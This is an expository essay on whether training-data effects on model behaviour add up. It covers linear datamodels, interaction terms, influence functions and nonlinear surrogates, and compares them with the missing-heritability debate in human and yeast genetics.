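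Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis*, prove the general version. They replace each zᵢ with (zᵢ − p)/√(p(1 − p)), which has mean 0 and variance 1, and expand the outcome in products of these new variables. Different products are uncorrelated, so the variance of the outcome is the sum of the squared coefficients, leaving out the constant. The best linear datamodel keeps exactly the terms with one source. Its mean squared error is

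Σ f̂_S² over all sets S of two or more sources,

where f̂_S is the coefficient of the product for set S. The residual of the best linear fit is therefore the total weight of all the interactions, as measured at that inclusion rate.

This result assumes that each item is included independently, whereas Ilyas and colleagues used subsets of a fixed size. The difference is negligible with 50,000 images but can matter with a few sources. In the extreme case of two sources and subsets of one, no run would show their combined effect.

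### Two sources that work only together

Suppose a model answers a question correctly only if its training data included both of two documents. The outcome is 1 with both and 0 otherwise, so each document's effect alone is 0 and the interaction contrast is 1. The whole effect of adding both documents therefore comes from their interaction.

The outcome equals 1 with probability p², so its variance is p²(1 − p²). The linear part, pz₁ + pz₂, has variance 2p² × p(1 − p). The share of the variance that a sum can explain is therefore

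2p³(1 − p) / [p²(1 − p)(1 + p)] = 2p/(1 + p).

Suppose instead that either document is enough. The model fails only when both are missing, so the same calculation applies with 1 − p in place of p, and the share is 2(1 − p)/(2 − p).

| Inclusion rate | Additive share if both are needed | Additive share if either is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 18% | 95% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 67% |
| 0.9 | 95% | 18% |

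At an inclusion rate of 0.9, a sum explains 95% of the variance in an outcome that neither document can produce alone. A good linear fit therefore does not show that the sources act separately, because the runs may have rarely included the combinations in which the sum fails.

Here, those are the runs with neither document, which make up 1% of the total. The fitted sum predicts 0.99 with both documents, 0.09 with one and −0.81 with neither. The first two predictions are close to the true values of 1 and 0. But the sum implies that removing both documents would lower the value by 1.8, when the true drop is 1.

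At a rate of 0.5, the two cases have the same fit and the same coefficients, 0.5 for each document. Only the constant differs, at −0.25 if both documents are needed and +0.25 if either is enough. Like the Shapley values discussed earlier, these coefficients cannot distinguish complementarity from redundancy, and here neither can the quality of fit.

The additive share falls when more sources must be present together. If the outcome needs all k sources and the inclusion rate is p, the share is kpᵏ⁻¹(1 − p)/(1 − pᵏ). With ten sources, this is 59% at an inclusion rate of 0.9 and about 1% at 0.5. Geneticists face the same problem when they measure additive genetic variance, which depends on how common each gene variant is. Their debate is covered in the next section.

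A poor linear fit is evidence of interactions only after the researcher has allowed for noise. Random variation between training runs, which no datamodel can predict, also lowers the explained share.

### One source, many scores

With two sources, the coefficient of the first is a weighted average of its two effects:

θ₁ = (1 − p) × (effect without the other source) + p × (effect with it).

This coefficient equals the source's effect alone plus p times the interaction contrast, where p is the share of runs that use the other intervention. In the earlier experiment with toxic pretraining data, filtering changed the toxicity score by −8.10 without DPO and by +11.41 with it. In a linear datamodel fitted to many such runs, the coefficient for filtering would be about −6.1 if a tenth of the runs used DPO, roughly zero if 42% did, and about +9.5 if nine tenths did. It would change only because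 the mix of runs changed, since models trained the same way would behave the same in every case.

For any number of sources, Saunshi and colleagues show that the coefficient is the average effect of adding the source to a random subset of the others. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* treats this average as a function of the inclusion rate p. At p = 1, the other sources are always present, so the average is the leave-one-out effect. At p = 0, it is the effect of the source alone. At p = 0.5, every subset of the others has equal weight, and the average is the Banzhaf value. Averaging the function over p from 0 to 1 gives the Shapley value.

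If effects add, the curve is flat and all these scores agree. Additivity can therefore be checked by fitting the datamodel at two inclusion rates and comparing the coefficients. A difference larger than the estimation error reveals an interaction. As with the 12-run ablation design described earlier, equal coefficients do not rule out interactions that cancel.

Ilyas and colleagues fitted datamodels with 10, 20, 50 and 75% of the data, and found that the datamodels for each proportion predicted the effects of some kinds of removal better than others. Estimation error may explain part of this pattern, but we would also expect it if the true effects were not quite additive.

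Influence functions fit into the same picture. Zhang, Duan and Zhang (2026), in *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution*, gave each source an adjustable weight, where 1 means full use, and approximated the outcome near the full dataset to second order. With enough runs, the coefficient of source i is then approximately

θᵢ ≈ gᵢ − (1 − p) Σⱼ Hᵢⱼ + ½(1 − 2p)Hᵢᵢ.

Here gᵢ, the influence score of source i, is the derivative of the outcome with respect to that source's weight, and Hᵢⱼ is the second derivative with respect to the weights of sources i and j. When the second derivatives are near zero, the linear datamodel and the influence function give the same answer. In a small classification problem where this nearly held, their scores correlated at 0.98 and 0.97 with actual leave-one-out effects.

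The two methods give different results when sources interact. For the outcome z₁z₂, the influence score is 1, the sum of second derivatives is 1 and Hᵢᵢ is 0, so the formula gives a coefficient of 1 − (1 − p) = p, as before. If either source alone is enough, the influence score is 0 and the coefficient is 1 − p. At an inclusion rate of 0.5, an influence function therefore gives two redundant sources a score of 0, while a datamodel gives each a coefficient of 0.5. Both results are correct, because the influence function describes small changes to the full dataset while the datamodel averages over many smaller datasets.

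### Estimating the residual without a datamodel

Fitting a linear datamodel with thousands of sources takes many training runs, and the fit may turn out to be poor. Saunshi and colleagues found a way to estimate the residual first. They train one model on a random subset and another on a related subset. To make the related subset, they keep each source's status, present or absent, with probability ρ and redraw it at random otherwise. The *noise stability* is the average product of the two outcomes:

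h(ρ) = B₀ + B₁ρ + B₂ρ² + B₃ρ³ + …,

where Bₖ is the sum of the squared coefficients for sets of k sources. A single source's contribution carries over to the second model with weight ρ. A pair's interaction carries over with weight only ρ², because both sources must keep their status.

Measuring h at a few values of ρ and fitting a polynomial gives estimates of B₀ and B₁. Since h(1) is the sum of all the Bₖ, the residual is h(1) − B₀ − B₁. For a behaviour that needs both of two documents, at an inclusion rate of 0.5, h(ρ) is (1 + 2ρ + ρ²)/16. The residual is 1/16 and the variance is 3/16, so a sum leaves a third of the variance unexplained, which matches the table above.

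The number of runs needed depends on the desired precision but not on the number of sources. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the researchers trained 12,000 networks at each of three values of ρ, using half of a pool of 10,000 images each time. For nearly half of 1,000 test images, the estimated residual was less than 10% of the total.

However, that total includes B₀, the square of the average outcome. Suppose an image has an average margin of 5, with a variance of 1 that comes entirely from interactions. The residual is then 1/26, or about 4% of the total, even though a sum explains none of the variation. Saunshi and colleagues found that linear fits were best for images that networks classified confidently, whether rightly or wrongly. This may be partly because such images have large average margins. Dividing the residual by h(1) − B₀ instead gives the share of the variation that a sum can't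 explain.

### Group effects that dwarf their parts

A linear datamodel can also give every member of a group a tiny score even when removing the whole group would have a large effect. Saunshi and colleagues give the example of a model that classifies a test image correctly only if it trained on more than half of a set of related images. When the inclusion rate is above 0.5, a typical run includes more than enough of them, so removing one almost never matters.

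For example, suppose there are 21 related images, the model needs at least 11 of them to answer correctly, and the inclusion rate is 0.9. An image makes a difference only if the run includes exactly ten of the other 20, so its coefficient is the probability of that, about 6 in a million. The coefficients of ten images add up to about 0.00006. But if someone removes those ten, the model needs all 11 that remain, and a run includes them all with probability 0.9¹¹, or 31%. The probability of a correct answer falls by about 69 percentage points, more than 10,000 times what the coefficients predict.

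When a group is a small part of the related set, the ratio of its effect to its summed scores grows exponentially with the group's size m, roughly as [1/(2(1 − p))]ᵐ⁻¹/m. At a rate of p = 0.9, each additional member multiplies the numerator by five.

Ilyas and colleagues did not see anything like this, perhaps partly because of the outcome they chose. If the model's probability of a correct answer rises with the number of related images along an S-shaped logistic curve, the interaction is removable, because group effects add exactly in log-odds. Ilyas and colleagues used the margin, which is closely related to log-odds.

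A datamodel may therefore be nearly additive for the margin but not for the error rate. A developer who cares about the rate of harmful replies can't assume that summed scores will predict that rate just because they fit the logits well. The developer can convert predicted log-odds back into probabilities, but should test the converted predictions against retrained models.

### Letting sources depend on each other

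*Simfluence* (2023) was an early alternative to additive scores. It simulates a training run one step at a time, predicting the loss on a test example after each step as α times the loss before it, plus β. Both numbers depend on the training examples used in that step. An example with α = 0.5 and β = 0 would lower the loss from 4 to 2 the first time and from 2 to 1 the second, so repeating it has diminishing returns. When β is always 0, the effects still add in the logarithm of the loss. Predicting the effect of two examples that help only when used together requires a different kind of model.

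A *kernel surrogate* predicts the outcome for a new subset from the outcomes of similar subsets. Zhang and colleagues measure similarity as e^(−γD), where D is the number of sources on which two subsets differ and γ controls how quickly similarity falls as D grows. Given enough observations, a kernel surrogate can represent any pattern of interactions. For classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, its residual error was about three quarters lower than a linear surrogate's, even though linear datamodels had looked so accurate on that dataset.

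The method saves computation by calculating the gradients of the network's outputs once, then solving a much smaller fitting problem for each subset instead of retraining the network. This assumes that the outputs change linearly with the weights. The error from this assumption averaged 0.4 to 2.4% across four kinds of task, but the method is likely to be less accurate when training moves the weights far from their starting values.

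The kernel surrogate predicted the results of retraining moderately better than the linear one. Zhang and colleagues trained small transformers on modular arithmetic and measured the rank correlation between predicted and actual outcomes on random subsets. For addition, the correlation was 0.18 with the linear surrogate and 0.30 with the kernel; for a quadratic formula, it was 0.44 and 0.52. The addition results varied a lot between the five runs, and even a correlation of 0.52 leaves much of the ranking unexplained. In reinforcement learning on ten simulated robot tasks, the linear surrogate reached 0.76 and the kernel 0.80.

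The training algorithm can also affect how well a sum predicts behaviour. In another test with the quadratic formula, the linear surrogate's rank correlation fell to 0.01 as ordinary training continued and the loss became more sharply curved. The correlation stayed fairly stable with optimisers that limit this curvature. A developer who changes the optimiser may therefore need to recheck whether effects add up.

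Kernel surrogates predict outcomes but do not identify the interactions responsible. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) fits a sum of small decision trees that branch on whether particular sources are present. It then converts the trees into products of sources, as in the expansion used by Saunshi and colleagues, and keeps the largest terms. On CIFAR-10, it identified near-duplicate training images as redundant. It also found images from different classes that helped more together than separately, presumably because together they define the boundary between their classes.

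These findings are examples for randomly chosen test images, and the paper mainly measures accuracy on words and image patches in a model's input, not on training data. The method also relies on large interactions having large lower-order terms, which help the trees find them. Suppose either of two sources alone raises the outcome from 0 to 1, but using both returns it to 0. At an inclusion rate of 0.5, both linear coefficients are 0 and all the variance comes from the interaction. Neither source alone improves the prediction, so trees that choose one branch at a time have no basis for starting with either. Butler and colleagues acknowledge that their method does worse on interactions without large lower-order terms, so it could miss a strong crossing interaction like this one.

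### Many sources, few patterns

Adding every possible interaction to a datamodel is hopeless with 24 sources, because there are 16.8 million subsets. Limiting the datamodel to pairs or triples makes it manageable but excludes larger combinations. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* instead assumes that the interactions follow a small number of patterns. One version has the form

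v̂(z) = Σᵣ Πⱼ (aᵣⱼ + bᵣⱼzⱼ),

which is a sum of R products, each with one factor per source. If an outcome needs all of ten sources, a single product can express this, although the interaction involves ten sources at once. The datamodel has 2dR numbers to estimate instead of 2ᵈ. A second version, called a tensor train, multiplies a chain of small matrices and can describe redundant sources compactly.

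The researchers first tested these datamodels on a task designed to produce strong interactions. Small transformers learned to follow chains of additions, such as starting at 2 and adding 4, then 7, then 3. Each chain needed two kinds of fact, each supplied by three interchangeable, optional training groups. The researchers trained transformers on random selections of the 24 groups and used 1,024 of the results to fit and tune each datamodel. The table gives the prediction error on new selections as a fraction of the outcome's variance. The last column gives the error in predicting how removing all three groups that supplied one kind of fact changes the log probability of a correct answer.

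| Datamodel | Prediction error | Error for joint removal |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.669 | 2.74 |
| Pairwise | 0.348 | 2.13 |
| Kernel | 0.257 | 2.10 |
| Tensor train | 0.071 | 1.40 |

The linear result is about as accurate as a sum can be. Suppose a model succeeds if it has at least one supplier of each fact and fails otherwise. With an inclusion rate of 0.5, the best possible sum would have an error of 0.60, and the best possible pairwise model would have an error of 0.19. The tensor train can go lower because it also represents larger interactions. Its advantage disappears when someone removes only one group, which usually has almost no effect. For those removals, a datamodel that used only the number of groups present was just as accurate.

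The evidence from ordinary fine-tuning is weaker. In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned the language model Qwen2-7B on invented associations between sports and music, using 88 different selections of ten document groups. A linear datamodel explained 57.9% of the variance in held-out outcomes (R² = 0.579), and the product form of the tensor model explained 66.8%. The pairwise model explained 56.5%, no better than the linear one. However, it had to estimate 56 numbers from fewer than 88 selections, so this result does not rule out pairwise interactions.

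The tensor model's advantage is also uncertain. Fitting it from eight random starting points and keeping the best fit gave an R² of 0.616, with a standard deviation of 0.133 across different splits of the data. Averaging several fits gave a more convincing 0.734, but none of the simpler datamodels were averaged.

The tensor train improved only slightly on the linear datamodel when the researchers fine-tuned another language model, RoBERTa, to classify news articles. With 128 observed selections, the median error in estimated Shapley values was 0.329 for the tensor train and 0.356 for the linear datamodel. A method that estimates Shapley values directly had an error of 0.123. Across different numbers of observations, kernel models and models limited to small interactions did better than tensor models.

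Yet on the same news dataset, a tensor train predicted much better than a linear datamodel when the classifier was naive Bayes, a much simpler model that counts words. With 128 selections of ten data groups, the prediction error was 0.522 for the linear datamodel and 0.041 for the tensor train. The two experiments also used different groups and error measures, so they are not directly comparable, but they show that a developer cannot judge from the dataset alone whether a sum will be good enough.

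More accurate prediction did not always lead to better choices of data either. In the task with 24 groups, the researchers used each datamodel to choose three groups for each of ten chains. The tensor train fitted to 1,024 observations gave a set with all the necessary facts for eight of the ten chains, no better than the linear datamodel. The kernel model did so for all ten, despite its larger prediction error.

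The usual benchmark for data attribution is poorly suited to finding such differences. It gives each source one score, adds up the scores in each test subset, and measures how closely the ranking of the totals matches the ranking of the actual outcomes. The researchers give an example with four sources and an outcome that needs at least one of the first two and at least one of the last two. Even with exact Shapley values, which by symmetry are 1/4 for every source, all six pairs of sources total 1/2, although only four of them produce the outcome.

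On a version of the chain task with eight groups, a kernel datamodel's direct predictions had a rank correlation of 0.738. Reducing the datamodel to one Shapley value per group and adding those values lowered the correlation to 0.386. A developer with enough training runs to fit a nonlinear datamodel should therefore use it directly to predict the effects of the specific removals they are considering, and check a few of those predictions by retraining.

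## The missing heritability debate and its lessons

Geneticists have long asked how much of the variation in an outcome can be explained by adding up separate effects. By 2009, the genetic variants they had identified accounted for only a small part of the variation that family studies attributed to genes. Some geneticists suspected that interactions between genes caused the gap. Most of the later evidence points to other causes, but the debate shows how easily people can misread both a good additive fit and a large unexplained remainder.

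### Dividing up the variance

Heritability describes differences between people in a population, not the make-up of any one person. Suppose height has variance V_P in some population, and genes and environment vary independently. Part of this variance, V_G, comes from genetic differences, and the rest comes from environment and chance. Geneticists divide V_G into three parts:

V_G = V_A + V_D + V_I.

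A person carries 0, 1 or 2 copies of each genetic variant. *Additive variance*, V_A, is the most variance that a weighted sum of these counts can explain. *Dominance variance*, V_D, arises when two copies of a variant do not have twice the effect of one. V_I comes from interaction between different genes, called *epistasis*. *Narrow-sense heritability* is h² = V_A/V_P, and *broad-sense heritability* is H² = V_G/V_P. V_A corresponds to the variance that the best linear datamodel explains, and V_I to the interactions that model leaves out.

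If a variant has frequency f and each copy changes the trait by β on average, it contributes 2f(1 − f)β² to the additive variance V_A. The average effect β depends on which other variants people carry, just as a datamodel's coefficient depends on what else the training runs included. Genes that interact can therefore produce additive variance. *Open problems in human trait genetics* (2022) distinguishes biological epistasis, in which variants interact at the molecular level, from statistical epistasis, a departure from a linear model in the population. Biological epistasis can be common even when statistical epistasis is small.

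### The gap in 2009

A genome-wide association study tests hundreds of thousands of genetic variants or more for a link with a trait. *Finding the missing heritability of complex diseases* (Manolio, Collins and colleagues, 2009) reviewed the results of these studies. Researchers had linked at least 40 regions of the genome to height, which has an estimated heritability of about 80%, but these explained only about 5% of the variance. For type 2 diabetes, 18 regions explained 6% of the heritability, and for Crohn's disease, an inflammation of the gut, 32 regions explained 20%. Age-related macular degeneration, an eye disease, was an exception, because five regions explained half of its heritability.

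Manolio and colleagues listed several possible explanations for the missing heritability. There might be many more variants with smaller effects, rare variants that the tests could not detect, or interactions between genes. The heritability estimate itself might also be too high, in which case no set of variants could explain all of it.

### Why twins can give too high a total

The usual total comes from comparing identical twins, who share all their variants, with fraternal twins, who share half on average. Let a, i and c be the shares of the trait's variance due to additive effects, pairwise epistasis and the environment that twins share. Ignoring dominance and larger interactions, the correlations between twins are

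r_MZ = a + i + c for identical twins,

r_DZ = a/2 + i/4 + c for fraternal twins.

The interaction term falls to a quarter because fraternal twins must share both variants for the interaction to make them alike, and the chance of sharing both is ½ × ½ = ¼. The noise-stability method for datamodels uses the same rule, in which a pair's interaction carries over to a related training run with weight ρ².

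The standard estimate of heritability doubles the difference between the correlations:

2(r_MZ − r_DZ) = a + 1.5i.

Suppose additive effects account for 0.4 of the variance in a trait, pairwise epistasis accounts for 0.2, and twins share no relevant environment. Then r_MZ = 0.6, r_DZ = 0.2 + 0.05 = 0.25, and the heritability estimate is 2 × (0.6 − 0.25) = 0.7. This is higher than both the narrow-sense heritability, 0.4, and the broad-sense heritability, 0.6. Even if geneticists found every variant, adding up the effects would explain only 0.4 of the estimated 0.7, so 43% of the heritability would still seem to be missing.

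The twin correlations may not reveal this. In the example, r_MZ is more than twice r_DZ, which geneticists treat as a sign of non-additive effects. But if the twins' shared environment adds 0.1 to both correlations, they become 0.7 and 0.35, the same as for a purely additive trait with a heritability of 0.7 and no shared-environment effect.

### Phantom heritability

Zuk, Hechter and colleagues (2012), in *The mystery of missing heritability*, argued that this error could be large. They defined *phantom heritability* as

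1 − (true h²)/(apparent h²),

which is the share of the apparent heritability that would remain unexplained after researchers had found every variant.

Their *limiting-pathway model* shows how it could arise. Suppose a trait depends on k biological processes, each perfectly additive, and the trait's value equals the lowest of the k. For example, a cell might build a molecular complex from several proteins in fixed proportions, so the scarcest protein limits how much of the complex it can make. Variants that raise the supply of a plentiful protein then have no effect, and genes in different pathways therefore interact.

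In one example with four pathways, each pathway had a heritability of 50%, and siblings shared half of the environmental variance. The correlation was 0.624 for identical twins and 0.354 for fraternal twins, giving an apparent heritability of 54.0%. The true narrow-sense heritability was 25.4%, so 53% of the apparent heritability was phantom.

For Crohn's disease, researchers had by then identified 71 regions, which explained 10.8% of the variance in *liability*, an unobserved risk score that causes disease when it passes a threshold. Heritability was estimated at 50%, so these regions accounted for 21.5% of it and 78.5% was missing. Zuk and colleagues found that a model with three pathways also fit how common the disease is and how often it affects siblings. Under this model, 62.8% of the estimated heritability is phantom, which is 80% of the missing part (62.8/78.5). The true heritability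 would then be 18.6%, and the same 71 regions would explain about 58% of it.

Testing pairs of variants for interactions would probably not reveal the problem. Zuk and colleagues considered two fairly strong variants in different pathways of a similar disease model. Detecting the variants would require about 4,900 people, while detecting their interaction would require about 450,000. Researchers studying 100,000 people could therefore find the variants, see almost no interactions and wrongly conclude that the trait was additive.

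Their model showed that the available data could not distinguish a trait with a large phantom share from one with none. They did not claim that interactions explained most of the missing heritability, and they expected researchers to find many more variants.

Zuk and colleagues also proposed a better way to estimate the total, using people who are almost unrelated. In the twin example, two people who share a fraction s of their variants and no environment have a correlation of 0.4s + 0.2s². At s = 0.1, additive effects contribute 0.04 and the interaction only 0.002. The slope of the correlation at low sharing therefore gives the additive variance, and they prove a version of this for any pattern of gene interactions. In simulations of the four-pathway trait with 1,000 people each, the estimates averaged 25.8%, close to the true 25.4%, with a standard deviation of 8.2 points.

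### How interacting genes produce additive variance

Hill, Goddard and Visscher had already given the main reply in *Data and Theory Point to Mainly Additive Genetic Variance for Complex Traits* (2008). They argued that so much genetic variance looks additive, even though genes plainly interact in cells, because most variants are either rare or nearly universal.

One of their examples has two genes, one with versions B and b and the other with versions C and c. People with BBCC or bbcc have a trait value of 2a, people with BBcc or bbCC have 0, and everyone else has a. B raises the trait in people with CC and lowers it in people with cc, so this is a crossing interaction. The table shows how much of the genetic variance is additive when B and C have the same frequency.

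| Frequency of B and C | Additive share of genetic variance |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% |
| 0.4 | 14% |
| 0.3 | 43% |
| 0.2 | 69% |
| 0.1 | 88% |

The biology is the same in every row. At a frequency of 0.5, B raises the trait as often as it lowers it, so its average effect is zero. At 0.1, most people have cc, so B nearly always lowers the trait, and this can be modelled as a fixed effect in a sum. Population genetics predicts that variants not under selection have frequencies concentrated near 0 and 1. Hill and colleagues averaged over such a distribution and got an additive share of 87% for a population of 100 and 92% for a population of 1,000.

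The result has exceptions. If any one of 100 genes alone can produce a trait, almost none of the variance is additive, even with this distribution. Hill and colleagues reject such extreme redundancy as a general account of traits because it cannot explain why siblings resemble each other as much as they do.

They also compiled twin correlations for 86 traits from one Australian laboratory. The correlations averaged 0.58 for identical twins and 0.29 for fraternal twins, the two-to-one ratio that additive effects predict. As the worked example showed, epistasis and shared environment can produce the same ratio, but only if c equals half of i. Hill and colleagues consider such a cancellation possible but unlikely. The cancellation is harder to dismiss for a single trait than for an average of 86 traits.

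### What the limiting-pathway model requires

*Assumptions and Properties of Limiting Pathway Models for Analysis of Epistasis* (Stringer, Derks and colleagues, 2013) tested how much phantom heritability depends on the model's assumptions. The original model assumes that the pathways are uncorrelated and have the same mean. If one of two pathways has a mean one standard deviation above the other's, the pathway with the higher mean is rarely the limiting one, and the phantom share falls by about half. Positive correlations between pathways, which are likely because many genes affect more than one pathway, also reduce the phantom share.

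For highly heritable traits, the model also has to assume that shared environment has a large effect. In the height data, the correlation was 0.89 for identical twins and 0.47 for fraternal twins. With four uncorrelated pathways, the model can reproduce these figures with a phantom share of 61%, but only if the twins' shared environment accounts for 39% of the variance in height. That seems implausible, and Stringer and colleagues note that adoption studies tend to support the genetic estimates from twins. The objection is weaker for less heritable traits. For levels of triglycerides (a type of fat) in the blood, two pathways give a phantom share of 25%, with shared environment accounting for only 7% of the variance.

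They also suggest that the pathways in the model for diseases could instead be separate diseases that doctors have grouped under one name, as they once did with types of breast cancer that respond differently to oestrogen. The genetics of each disease could be additive, and the interaction would appear only because the diagnosis combines the diseases. A developer who labels a model unsafe if it fails any of three tests can create interactions in the same way, even if interventions have additive effects on each test score.

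### Searching for interactions directly

Studies that looked directly for non-additive variance in people have found little of it in most traits, although they have covered only some of its possible forms. *A Model of Compound Heterozygous, Loss-of-Function Alleles Is Broadly Consistent with Observations* (2017) reports that studies of unrelated people found negligible dominance variance for most traits, while a study of more than 10,000 Swedish twins inferred significant non-additive variance for most of the 18 traits it examined. The paper shows that certain models of gene action would produce both results.

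*Discovering non-additive heritability using additive GWAS summary statistics* (2024) looked for interactions between nearby genetic variants in 25 traits. In UK Biobank, a large British health study, heritability estimates with and without these interactions were almost perfectly correlated across traits (r² = 0.988). The evidence for interactions was strongest in height, which researchers often treat as a standard example of an additive trait.

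A newer search found many non-additive effects closer to the genes. *Deviations from genetic additivity driven by rare variants at biobank scale* (2026) analysed up to 399,943 people and 2,906 blood proteins. In about a third of its comparisons between a gene and the protein it encodes, two copies of a variant did not have twice the effect of one. This is dominance rather than interaction between genes, but it fits the distinction between mechanism and variance.

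Yeast experiments avoid some of the difficulties of human data. When researchers cross two strains, each offspring inherits each variant from one parent or the other, so every variant has a frequency of about one half, as in a datamodel experiment with an inclusion rate of 0.5. Rare variants therefore cannot make an interaction look additive, which makes a cross a harder test of additivity than a human population.

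In a 2013 study, Bloom and colleagues measured 46 traits in 1,008 offspring of one cross. They estimated the contribution of interactions by subtracting the share of variance due to additive effects from the share that was repeatable across measurements. This could overstate interactions, because the remainder also included anything else that consistently distinguished the offspring. Bloom, Kotenko and colleagues therefore estimated pairwise interactions directly in *Genetic interactions contribute less than additive effects to quantitative trait variation* (2015), using 4,390 offspring and 20 traits. Additive effects explained a median of 43% of the variance and pairwise interactions 9%, even though the researchers had favoured traits that seemed likely to involve interactions. The strongest single genetic location explained 26% of the variance in a trait, while the strongest interaction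 explained 3.3%.

Other yeast populations look less additive. *Pervasive context-dependent effects in the genetic architecture of complex and quantitative traits* (2026) crossed more than two parents and measured growth under ten conditions. Genetic differences explained 95 to 99% of the variance in growth. Additive effects explained 76% in one condition but only 38% in another, where non-additive effects accounted for more than half of the variance. *Genetic Interactions Involving Five or More Genes Contribute to a Complex Trait* (2014) describes an extreme case, in which a large change in the shape of yeast colonies depends on several genes at once.

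Zuk and colleagues cite another kind of experiment, in which researchers replaced one chromosome at a time in mice and rats with the matching one from a donor strain. For dozens of traits, the separate effects added up to more than the effect of the donor's whole genome, with a median ratio of eight. A developer would see the same pattern after adding redundant interventions to a bare recipe one at a time and summing their effects.

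### What whole genomes found

The first large step in closing the gap was to stop requiring each variant to reach statistical significance on its own. *Common SNPs explain a large proportion of the heritability for human height* (2010) estimated the joint contribution of 294,831 common variants by comparing the genetic similarity of 3,925 unrelated people with their similarity in height. Most of the missing heritability was spread over variants whose effects were too small to detect individually. Like the method that Zuk and colleagues proposed, this approach uses people who share little of their genome, so interactions do not inflate its estimate.

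*Estimation and mapping of the missing heritability of human phenotypes* (Wainschtein, Zhang and colleagues, 2026; first online November 2025) applied the approach to the complete genomes of 347,630 people in UK Biobank. It covered 34 traits and 40 million variants, including some that only one in several thousand people carry. The table shows how the figures for height have changed.

| What the estimate for height covers | Share of variance |
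|---|---|
| 40 identified regions (2009) | 5% |
| All common variants tested, identified or not (2010) | 45% |
| 12,111 identified associations with common variants | about 40% |
| All measured variants, common and rare (2025) | 71% |
| Relatives in the same 2025 study | 88% |

The third row comes from a study of 5.4 million people that *Whole-genome sequencing analysis of anthropometric traits in 672,976 individuals* (2026) cites. The 2026 paper still describes a substantial part of height's heritability as unaccounted for, because it compares the 40% from identified variants with a total of about 80%.

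Across the 34 traits, the measured variants captured an average of 88% of the heritability estimated from relatives, with 68 percentage points coming from common variants and 20 from rare ones. The published heritability estimates average about 28% of the variance when based on genomes and 33% when based on relatives, a gap of about five percentage points. For 15 traits with precise estimates, the difference was not statistically significant. But the measured variants captured only about a third of the heritability of telomere length (telomeres are the protective ends of chromosomes) and half of the heritability of number of children.

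Wainschtein and colleagues name several possible sources of the remaining 12%: even rarer variants, long structural changes in DNA, and the roughly 8% of the genome missing from their reference sequence. Non-additive effects and correlations between genes and environment might also have inflated the estimates from relatives, although the researchers included a separate term to absorb such effects. They do not settle how much each source contributes.

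The gap is much larger if the total comes from twin studies. The commentary *The missing heritability question is now (mostly) answered* puts the average twin estimate at 50 to 60% of the variance, compared with about 30% from three methods that use DNA. It argues that twin studies are wrong because identical twins have more similar environments than fraternal twins. *Solving the missing heritability problem* (Young, 2019) had already called equal environments the most important assumption in the twin method, and warned that more sequencing would not remove such methodological problems.

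The commentary's case against interactions is based on comparing two of the three methods. The first compares siblings who happen to share more or less of their DNA, and the second draws mostly on people from different families. In the worked example with additive variance of 0.4 and epistatic variance of 0.2, the first method would give 0.6 and the second 0.4. The published averages for both were about 30%, which suggests that interactions are small, but the two studies covered mostly different traits. For body mass index, which has estimates from both methods, the first gives 39 to 55% and the second about 30%, so interactions may matter there.

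*The Good News Is That One Side Has Definitively Won*, another commentary, says that people on both sides think the debate is settled but disagree about the answer. On the evidence so far, many small additive effects explain most of the heritability that was missing in 2009, and inflated twin estimates probably explain much of the rest. Interactions could still matter for particular traits, but there is little sign that they generally account for most of the gap.

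### Variance is not cause

In his 1974 article *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (Lewontin, 2006), the biologist Richard Lewontin objected to treating shares of variance as shares of causation. His objection would apply even if the variance were fully explained. If two men build a wall and each lays bricks, we can measure their contributions by counting the bricks. If one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing the volumes of mortar and bricks would be absurd. Statisticians instead divide up the variation between walls, but that is a different question from how much each man contributed to a wall.

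The result of an analysis of variance also depends on which genotypes and environments are common in the population at the time. Lewontin asks readers to imagine two genotypes, one that does better in the cold and one that does better in the heat. In a population that lives mostly in the cold, the analysis shows a strong effect of genotype and almost no interaction between genotype and temperature. Across the whole range of temperatures, it shows a strong interaction and no overall advantage for either genotype.

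A cause that does not vary also explains no variance. If every model in a study has had safety training, then safety training accounts for 0% of the variance in harmful replies, however much it reduces them. Even when a cause varies, its share of the variance is a poor guide to the effect of changing it. Zuk and colleagues mention the gene for the enzyme HMG-CoA reductase. Variants of this gene explain only a tiny fraction of the variation in cholesterol, but the enzyme is the target of powerful cholesterol-lowering drugs.

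Lewontin adds that removing a source of variation can increase the total variance. Suppose the rate of harmful replies is 10% with neither filtering nor fine-tuning, 10% with filtering alone, 20% with fine-tuning alone and 0% with both. If the four recipes are equally common, the variance is 50 (in squared percentage points). If the developer then fine-tunes every model, fine-tuning no longer varies, but half the models have a rate of 20% and half have 0%, so the variance rises to 100.

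These problems disappear only when effects add, because each cause then has the same effect in every context. Lewontin thought this explained the appeal of assuming additivity. He also rejected the defence that an additive model is a good first approximation, like the first term of a Taylor series, because such an approximation holds only near the point where it was made. Influence functions have the same limitation.

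A weighted sum of variants can predict disease risk in a similar population without describing how the disease works. Lewontin's conclusion that the analysis of variance had almost no legitimate use in human genetics therefore goes too far if the aim is prediction. But his objection does apply to anyone who uses the same sum to predict the effect of an intervention that changes the population or its environment.

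### What carries over to training

The inclusion rate in a datamodel plays the same role as allele frequency in a population, because the share of variance that additive effects explain depends on it. In the earlier example of two documents that work only together, that share was 2p/(1 + p), where p is the inclusion rate. Allele frequencies are facts about a population that people care about, whereas the researcher chooses the inclusion rates in a datamodel experiment. A claim that additive effects explain 90% of the variance in toxicity therefore means little without those rates.

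When a datamodel explains less than expected, the developer has the same three possible explanations as the geneticists: missing causes, a wrong estimate of the total to be explained, and interactions. Suppose a linear datamodel explains 60% of the variance in toxicity between models. The developer can train every recipe twice with different seeds, which is like studying identical twins who grew up apart. If the correlation between repeats is 0.65, the recipes determine about 65% of the variance. Interactions can then account for at most about five percentage points, and most of the unexplained 40% is noise.

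If the correlation is 0.95 instead, interactions might account for 35 points, but the total could also be too high. Perhaps the developer ran both copies of each recipe on the same day with the same version of the training code, and that version affected toxicity. The repeats would then resemble each other for a reason unrelated to the listed interventions, as twins do when they share an environment. An unlisted dataset that always accompanied certain recipes would have a similar effect. Randomly assigning code versions to runs and checking for unlisted differences would help rule out these explanations.

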